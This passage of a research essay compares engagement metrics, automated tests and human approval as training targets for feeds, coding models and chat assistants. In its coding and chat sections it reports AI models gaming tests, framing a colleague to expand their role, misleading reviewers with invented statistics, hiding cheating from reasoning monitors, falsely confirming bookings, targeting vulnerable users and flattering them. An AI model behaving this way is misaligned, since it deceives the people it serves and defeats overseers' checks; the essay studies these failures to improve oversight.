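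### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". It set the weights partly by surveying over 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to internal documents that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people involved merely belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

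Human judgement had shaped the formula, but it still counted behaviour. A long, angry comment earned as many points as a long, kind one from the same person. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, observed that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in a test against a group without the change, only 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

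Publishers and politicians adapted to the formula. That autumn the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Both had reasons to blame Facebook, since the new ranking had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic and a party might not want to take responsibility for its own tone. But Facebook's own researchers also concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook.

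Facebook's data scientists proposed removing the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company removed it for civic and health posts in spring 2020. When a manager, Anna Stepanov, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI is the interactions metric). Facebook had adopted this metric to stand in for people's well-being, and it now judged any fix to the metric by its effect on the metric itself. Facebook later reduced the weight of an angry reaction to zero, and in 2021 it began putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

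### Surveys that had to pay their way

Facebook also tried ranking posts by what users said about them. In 2020 its staff asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers, and demoted posts that the model predicted users would call bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that this made objectionable posts less visible. But it also reduced how often people opened Facebook, so the team tried a weaker demotion on more posts. The second version left more objectionable content in the feed but did not reduce use, and it was approved.

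A more recent attempt went better for the company. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked randomly chosen users of Facebook's short-video feed to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's older rules of thumb marked a video as a match, users agreed only about 48% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63%. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta kept the model as one input among several, giving a "modest boost" to videos predicted to interest people.

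These are Meta's figures for its own product, and the survey measures interest, which people can have in videos they would be better off not watching. Still, the rise in engagement suggests that survey answers can add information that likes and watch time miss. The two cases also suggest that the survey signals kept in a feed will tend to be those that agree with the outcome metric anyway, since Meta kept the survey that raised engagement and had weakened the one that lowered use.

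### Changing the feed for real users

For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, outside researchers led by William Brady ran their own feeds on Bluesky, a platform whose open design allows this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 partisan users to an engagement feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. Because they wrote the engagement algorithm themselves, the doubt about Musk's tweets doesn't apply here. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

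The third feed promoted what the researchers considered healthy content, and so did the feeds in a larger experiment. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rerank Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or credible news. On average, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party relative to one's own by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

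Neither experiment tested a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, so they don't settle how ranking by engagement compares with ranking by surveys. They show that some side effects of ranking by engagement can be avoided with little loss to the platform. Stray's experiment also gives a reason not to treat users' reports as decisive. Adding credible news produced one of the larger reductions in partisan dislike, 0.044 SD, but worsened people's reports of their experience by 0.068 SD. A system trained on those reports would have learned to remove the news. Milli's third feed has the same problem, since people can be happier with a feed that makes them get along less well with each other.

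### Engagement and survey answers as targets

Engagement is a good measure of whether people keep using a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell on average by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But a platform can misjudge whether people will keep using it if it measures engagement too soon. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, they were more active after one month but less active after two years. In Milli's data, engagement is also a reasonably good measure of whether people are glad of what they read, except on politics.

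Survey answers are closer than engagement to the intended goal, because surveys ask about it. But the ranking system mostly uses predictions of those answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they account for only about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend on the wording of the question, and people rarely give less than 4 out of 5. Workshop participants said that a platform could try out wordings until an innocuous question justified a controversial intervention.

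There is much more evidence on optimizing for engagement than for survey answers, because platforms have done it for years and publishers write to get it. In Facebook's case the distortions appeared within months. No documented feed has optimized nearly as hard for survey answers. These are partly protected because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so an organised group can't flood the system with answers as it can with likes. The model that predicts the answers is easier to manipulate. Meta's takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so a publisher who learned which patterns of engagement go with satisfied answers could aim for those patterns.

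Ranking by engagement fails in large but noticeable ways. Users complained, publishers wrote in, and Facebook's own researchers documented the harm, although the company took years to correct it because it was attached to the metric. The failures of a feed ranked by stated preference would probably be harder to notice. People are unlikely to complain about missing posts from the other political side when they never wanted them, and their satisfaction would show up in surveys as an improvement. Milli's team found the pattern because they had also asked about the politics of each tweet. A platform that asks only whether a video matches someone's interests would miss it.

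## Program code judged by tests and by human reviewers

Code is one of the few kinds of work where researchers can compare an outcome metric with human judgement and then find out which was right. Someone who commissions a sorting program can run it and see whether the list comes out sorted, whereas a platform that ranks posts has no direct way to check whether a post did its reader any good.

The outcome metric is the automated test. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, and the score is usually whether the program passes every test. The human judgement comes from a reviewer, who reads a proposed change (a "pull request"), perhaps tries it out, and either accepts it ("merges" it) or sends it back. On open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, the reviewer is usually a maintainer, someone who looks after the project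 and decides what goes into it. The reviewer's verdict is mostly foresight approval, because it comes before anyone relies on the change, but a reviewer who runs the code sees some of the consequences before deciding.

Most of the work people want from AI has no reference standard, meaning a better measure against which two proxies can be checked. With code, however, researchers can hold back some of the tests, so that a program written only to pass the visible tests fails the hidden ones. Faults also show up later, when people use the program.

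*Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how models cheat on tests, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of cheating, since an honest mistake can have the same result. It therefore uses a monitor that reads each program alongside both sets of tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that hidden tests taken from pull requests can also reject good programs, because programmers write them to check one particular change without allowing for every acceptable solution.

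### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two proxies twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source libraries. Each task had taken the original developers between twenty minutes and four hours. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution online.

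METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge as it stood. Even the four that had passed every test needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task.

One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The agent's function worked, but it rewrote a step for which the library already had a function, checked its inputs more than necessary, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The developers' tests missed these problems because they checked only what the function returned. Missing tests and poor formatting were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so passing was a poor indicator of quality in these other respects. Only four attempts passed, though, and both libraries have stricter standards than most software.

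The reviewers in that study also would not have had to maintain the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) instead recruited four active maintainers from three projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects, which scores each solution by running tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. METR did not tell them which changes came from an AI.

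METR also mixed in 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, even though all of them had passed review before, which suggests that a single verdict depends partly on the reviewer. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted received a score of 50%.

On that scale, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than by the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

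Some rejections were about style, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which a reader might reasonably care less about. Others were for changes that broke something else in the project or didn't fix the reported problem at all. METR also tried a lower standard, counting any change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

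The conditions differed somewhat from real work. The maintainers had no automated checks, although METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests, and it asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. But each model had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The gap also varied a lot, from 18 points for one project to 43 for another. Because two of the three projects had a single maintainer each, it is unclear how much of that variation comes from the project and how much from the person.

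These maintainers come closest so far to giving reflective approval. They knew the code well, METR asked them to review as they would in their ordinary work, and they noticed faults that the tests missed. But the comparison favors them over the tests, because nobody had trained any of the five models to get changes approved by these four people. Developers do train models to pass tests, and METR suggests this is one reason the models might do better on work that a test can score.

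### Training on tests that a model can cheat

In reinforcement learning on code, the model earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests. If a trick passes the tests without doing the task, training reinforces the trick too.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models use such tricks. It alters coding tasks so that the tests contradict the instructions, which means a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones.

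Those models had already been trained. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied how training affects cheating by training gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can modify, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. On one set of impossible tasks not used in training, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

They also trained versions of the model to follow a set of written rules, one of which told it never to game an evaluation. These versions also learned to cheat on the coding tasks. Adding training in which an AI judge rewarded answers that followed the rules didn't reduce this cheating. The rules did reduce cheating on short text tasks that looked nothing like the coding ones. The judge seems to have scored a separate set of prompts, not the exploitable tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge that read every program would have affected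 the cheating.

Developers can fix tests once they find the faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a developer's account of one training run, records 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks. Some of the public collections leaked the answers, and others contained broken tasks. The developers had audited the tasks beforehand, but they write that the real test of the tasks was training itself, when increasingly capable systems were being optimized for reward. They found the faults by reviewing what the systems had done. So even training on tests relied on someone looking at a program that passed and judging that it should have failed.

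Some researchers have found that cheating on tests can change how a model behaves elsewhere, as well as producing bad programs. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that this had happened in its own training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute with openly available models. In one version of the experiment, they described the tests' weaknesses to four models and asked the models not to exploit them. All four learned to exploit them under most of the training settings.

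The wider effects were much less consistent. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate evidence against a human colleague to expand its own role. The largest Olmo model trained this way did so in 27% of trials, while the largest GPT-OSS model misbehaved only slightly more than a copy trained on the same tasks with the weaknesses removed. In another version, in which the models learned about the weaknesses from invented documents, two runs of the same small model framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. Its control copy also drifted slightly towards bad behaviour without any cheating, so these high rates are harder to interpret.

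Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer pattern in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and repeated the training five times. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating on almost every task by the end of 24 training steps. Its score on a range of tests for harmful and deceptive behaviour began to rise at about the same time as the cheating. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, so the cheating appears to be responsible rather than the training itself.

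Telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable in this case prevented the wider effect, but not the cheating. The model scored about the same on the other tests as models that had never cheated. One possible explanation is that the model learned from its original training text to associate cheating with being generally untrustworthy, and that the instructions break this association. Teaching the model the same thing in advance, through tens of thousands of invented documents, didn't work. The model spoke well of test-gaming, even under hostile questioning, but ended up worse than models that weren't trained on the documents. According to Jose and Stastny, the team at the Institute saw no measurable benefit from the changed instructions in its own models, so it's unclear how well the remedy works on other models.

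These results support criticism of outcome metrics, but the problem they show is not specific to such metrics. It seems to arise when training rewards a model for something the model has learned to associate with dishonesty. A human judge who approves work that only looks finished gives the same kind of reward, so the effect would probably occur with human judges too, though none of these experiments tested that.

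### Ten minutes with a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how human reviewers are affected when a model is trained to satisfy them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the programming half of the study, they used difficult algorithmic problems with an average of about 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed all of them.

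The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they ran a pilot study to see how reviewers worked. The reviewers mostly judged each program by writing a couple of simple tests, 2.4 on average, and checking the results. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, which was nearly as high as the correlation between one reviewer and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

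After training, ten students with Python experience reviewed programs by the original model and the trained one, without knowing which model had written each. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although those programs were barely more likely to be correct than the original model's.

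The reviewers misjudged 31.3% of programs before the model's training and 45.7% after it, which is not far from guessing. The share of faulty programs they approved rose from about 30% to about 48%. Nine out of ten reviewers made more mistakes than before. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra mistakes were not due to less effort.

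Without anyone intending it, the faulty programs had changed in ways that made their faults harder for reviewers to catch. They tended to pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, which the model had never seen, while the original model's faulty programs typically failed the first. They were also harder to read, so reviewers relied on tests instead of following the logic, and they contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first.

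A defender of human judgement could fairly object that the programming experiment trained on two tests rather than human approval, so it shows the weakness of a limited outcome metric as much as the weakness of reviewers. It seems to show both, because the tests and the reviewers missed the same errors.

The other half of the study is harder to dismiss. A model chose one of two answers to each question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Here the researchers trained the model using two models of real human judgement. One learned from ratings that members of the public had given to chatbots. The other learned from people who had unlimited time to judge arguments about passages, which is nearer to reflective approval.

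With public ratings, the readers' error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. With the unhurried judgements it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models had learned to quote selectively, invent convincing statistics and keep wrong arguments consistent.

So training on an estimate of slower judgement didn't protect people who judged quickly. Judges with more time might have caught the bad arguments, but Wen and colleagues measured only the three-minute verdicts. If they would have caught them, the fault lies in the model that predicted their views. That would be a different problem for reflective approval, because developers can only use it through such predictions.

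Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did get better at the task, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. In this study, the thorough measure of results was a better training target than either the approval of hurried people or the predicted approval of unhurried people.

The study is old by the field's standards. Its models had seven billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the one Jose and Stastny trained, and its reviewers were students working on unfamiliar puzzles. METR's later work shows that maintainers who know a project catch a good deal that tests miss. But their verdicts were far from consistent, and the models they reviewed had not trained on those verdicts. Neither study tested how an expert would fare against a model trained for months to get past that expert.

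### Help for the reviewer

Christiano expected AI assistants to help Hugh keep up with Arthur. This ought to work well in code review, since an assistant can read quickly, doesn't get bored and can propose inputs that might make a program fail.

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) asked ChatGPT to review 179 pull requests in which human reviewers had made 447 identifiable suggestions for improving the code. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions the humans had made, and raised many issues they hadn't mentioned. It could therefore be useful or distracting alongside a human reviewer, depending on how many of the extra issues matter.

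Cihan and İçöz (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, tested how well GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether a program is correct, using 492 AI-written programs and 164 reference solutions. They concluded that the models' reviews could help but risked faulty outputs, and recommended keeping a person in the process. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend systematically to overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements, with biases that arise when the prompt asks for an explanation and a fix. This is a problem because a human reviewer would most want an explanation from an assistant.

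An AI assistant makes human review a better training signal if reviewers accept fewer faulty programs with it than without it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) observed developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, as they tried two AI tools, one that led the review and one that answered questions. It concluded that such tools can add to human reviewers but not replace them. However, the study examined how developers perceived and used the tools, and people may like an assistant that doesn't make them more accurate. The ChatGPT comparison leaves controlled experiments on people and AI reviewing together to future work.

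There is also some evidence that AI judges get worse as the model they judge changes. In coding experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by versions that had learned the written rules than by the plain model. This was a side effect, because the training rewarded passing the tests, not evading a monitor. Training that rewarded evasion would presumably have produced more of it.

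Golechha and colleagues saw something related when they penalized a model for straying from its original behaviour. In some runs, the model kept trying to solve the problem honestly in its written reasoning but then submitted a program that cheated. An assistant that read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

Debate is another proposal for strengthening a judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge, who may know much less than either of them, decides which has the better case. Proponents hope that pointing out a flaw in a false argument is easier than hiding one. Wen and colleagues cite two experiments. Julian Michael and others reported in 2023 that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts. Akbir Khan, a co-author of Wen's study, and others reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

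Wen and colleagues' model also became more persuasive, but its judges ended up further from the truth, probably because they heard only one side. An invented statistic works well on a reader with three minutes and a long passage, but much less well when an opponent is there to point out that the passage doesn't contain it. With code, an opponent could do even better by producing an input that makes the program fail, which the judge could check without trusting either side.

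It is less certain that this would restore accuracy in the cases that matter. Wen and colleagues note that most methods for helping human evaluators, such as debate, written critiques, suggested test cases and breaking a task into parts, had not been tested on subtle, misleading errors of the kind their own training produced. An assistant that finds ordinary bugs may still miss those in programs that training has selected for getting past a reviewer.

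### How each failure came to light

Both proxies failed when models were trained on them. A model given exploitable tests learned to cheat on nearly all of them within a short training run, although it had hints about the weaknesses. A model trained on a stand-in for reviewers gained 14 points in approval but barely improved in correctness. The two results aren't comparable, because nobody has applied the same amount of training to tests and to expert reviewers in a single experiment.

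The failures differ more clearly in who could notice them. A cheated test leaves a program that anyone can read and rerun, and a developer who finds the trick can fix the flaw for every later attempt. The developers of Avalon-M1 did this 305 times. It took effort, and nobody knows how many flaws they missed, but the fixes stayed in place. Reviewers who approve a bad program have no such record to go back to, and those in the study by Wen and colleagues gave no sign of having noticed their errors. The researchers found the errors using dozens of tests that the reviewers hadn't seen. Wen and colleagues point out that spot checks by developers might not have helped, because the same programs could mislead them too. A technique for detecting deception from a model's internal activity didn't help either. It had been almost perfect on a model with deliberately planted faults but did no better than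 chance here.

In programming, the failures of the metric were often large and sometimes spread to other behaviour, but people could find and correct them. The failures of quick human judgement were smaller but much harder to see. This counts against a simple version of the case for reflective approval, that human judgement fails more gracefully than metrics do.

Training only on tests would leave out qualities that maintainers care about. They rejected about half of the changes that had passed tests, often for reasons that nobody has managed to write as a test, such as whether the next person will be able to understand the code. A sensible arrangement would use thorough tests for whatever they can check and expert reviewers for the rest. Rotating the reviewers, or keeping some of their verdicts out of training, would leave some judgments to check the model against. Models that write their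 own tests complicate this arrangement, and one of the MONA experiments used such a model.

METR used maintainers' decisions as its standard for good code. It notes, as a limitation of its study, that this standard may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code in open-source projects.

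## Chat assistants trained on users' immediate approval

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job cannot run a test to check the answer, and the company behind the chatbot rarely learns how things turned out. The company can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on each reply, which are free and come from the person the reply was meant to help. These ratings record immediate approval, since a click takes about a second and people often rate a reply before acting on the advice.

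### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice explained why it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail and a more complicated cause.

OpenAI updates the model by first training it on examples of good answers, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher training data.

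Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy means flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of honesty. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human raters instead of giving better answers, so a sycophantic reply is an exploit in the sense used here.

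OpenAI's two accounts don't include the weights of the signals, but invented numbers show how adding a useful signal can end up favoring flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus *w* times the thumbs score, the honest reply gets the higher total when *w* is below 0.5, and the flattering reply does when *w* is above 0.5. At a low weight, the thumbs signal might well improve the model, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

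Before launch, OpenAI ran the new model on test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between replies and usage with other users'. These users seemed to like the update. But both the new training signal and the A/B test used thumbs ratings, so the test partly measured how well training had raised those ratings. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

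OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend significant time talking with each new model. Some of these testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these few testers' impressions. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation.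 On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so this was a large failure. But people noticed it within days, and OpenAI could correct it because it still had the old model. As with Christiano's apathetic Hugh, the fault affected many conversations in much the same way. A model that flattered only a few susceptible people would have been harder to catch.

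### Training on simulated users

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced such a model in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

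"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" tested four settings: a chatbot acting as a therapist, an assistant making bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and questions about politics. The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In the therapy setting, it encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or steal.

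These first results are not very surprising, because the researchers had designed every simulated user to reward such behaviour. They then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users were easy to influence. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

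An average approval rate can easily hide this kind of harm. Suppose 60% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up both before and after training, while the share among the susceptible 2% rises from 10% to 90%. A company running an A/B test would see the overall rate rise by 1.6 percentage points and count it as a slight improvement, though the entire gain came from users the model was harming.

Standard tests did little better. Two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language often showed no change, even when every user in training rewarded bad behaviour. In the 2% case, the scores no longer differed from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the safety training had worked.

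When the researchers let one of the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning, though they caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer. A monitor checking the reasoning for bad intent could have found expressions of concern for the user.

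Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which is the study's obvious weakness. They admit that the setting in which users considered trying something harmful was unrealistic, because those who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. They argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward harmful replies. Later evidence supports part of this. Wen and colleagues found with real people that training on approval can make a model more misleading, and the GPT-4o update showed at full scale that user ratings can push a model towards flattery. OpenAI's accounts of the update don't mention any targeting of vulnerable users, but its averages wouldn't have revealed it.

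The simulation also points to a difference between users and paid raters in how much the model knows about them. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It knows a good deal about the user, who may have just described a divorce or a drinking problem, and it can fit the trick to the person. A customer who rates a shopping assistant is in the same position as the user, and asking either of them to think for longer would not change what the model knows.

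### Ratings and regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what real users reward. The researchers studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation from "none" to "severe", so that the researchers didn't have to read people's chats.

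Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with the potential for severe distortion. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those in technical areas such as software.

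These are estimates of risk that depend on another model's judgement. Over 95% of that model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers don't claim precise rates.

Sharma and colleagues also used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training directly on these ratings would therefore to some extent reward the model for taking over people's judgement.

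The researchers also looked for signs that the risk had become real, such as a user saying they had sent a message the model wrote. These signs were very rare in the main sample, appearing in about 0.018% of conversations for distorted actions and 0.048% for distorted beliefs. Some users who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives later expressed regret, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the rated sample, users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average to conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements.

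This seems to show the gap between immediate and reflective approval directly, since the person likes the draft, sends it, sees what happens and wishes they hadn't. But the comparison is partly circular. The researchers identified these conversations partly by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will tend to rate it badly. The figures also don't show how many of the people who liked their drafts would later have changed their minds. Because the researchers had only single conversations, they missed anyone who regretted a message and never came back to say so.

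People who had adopted false beliefs behaved differently. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, which the model had confirmed, and ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of them still said they held the belief, and their conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average even after they had acted. They had time to think and saw some of the consequences, but they interpreted those consequences through the belief. Time alone was not enough, and they seem to have needed someone outside the conversation to question what the model had told them.

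Higher ratings don't prove that the users were making a mistake. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their result could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Someone who hates writing difficult emails might be glad to have handed the job over, both now and in ten years. The researchers count regularly handing over significant decisions as a risk whether or not the person would endorse it on reflection, because they usually can't tell from a single transcript what the person values.

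Randomized trials can measure the effects on people more directly. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Kirk and others and by Luettgau and others, that found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained conversations with AI. They also cite work by Cheng and others, who found that people were less willing to repair a real conflict after talking with a sycophantic model.

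Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, which owns the data. Anthropic has acknowledged that outside researchers must either rely on analyses that often address AI companies' own questions or use public data that may not reflect ordinary use. It has since let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude's usage data. A company would have little reason to invent the study's least flattering finding, that people reward conversations that may harm them.

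Companies mostly train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer, rather than directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The assistant is rewarded according to the model's predictions. Researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best. Choosing from more replies puts more optimization pressure on the preference model, but the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as the number of replies increased.

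This preference model was better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage the behaviour either. Choosing the best of 32 replies is also light pressure compared with full training. The AI grader that judged which replies were disempowering was unreliable. It sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

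### Endorsement on reflection as a written rule

Developers can also write a rule that the assistant should respect what people would think on reflection, and train it to follow that rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. On dependence, it states: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

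The authors give the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and might not want to learn how to write it. Relying on Claude is fine in that case, but not if the person has said they want to improve their skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. The authors also warn against flattery and against products that serve people's short-term interests but harm them in the long term.

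This is close to Christiano's wording for Arthur, but Arthur was to apply such a test to every action, whereas Askell and colleagues apply it only to reliance. Their document mostly asks for good values and judgement, and puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. They also tell Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. A model that overrode people's requests because of what it thought they would want on reflection would be paternalistic, and might be wrong about what they would want.

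OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It includes principles of honesty and transparency and, according to OpenAI, explicitly discourages sycophancy. It already did so in April 2025, when the company released a sycophantic model. OpenAI wrote that it starts with the Model Spec's principles and teaches its models to apply them using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The factors it considers when choosing reward signals include agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answers. In the April update, feedback meant to teach the model these principles seems to have made it sycophantic.

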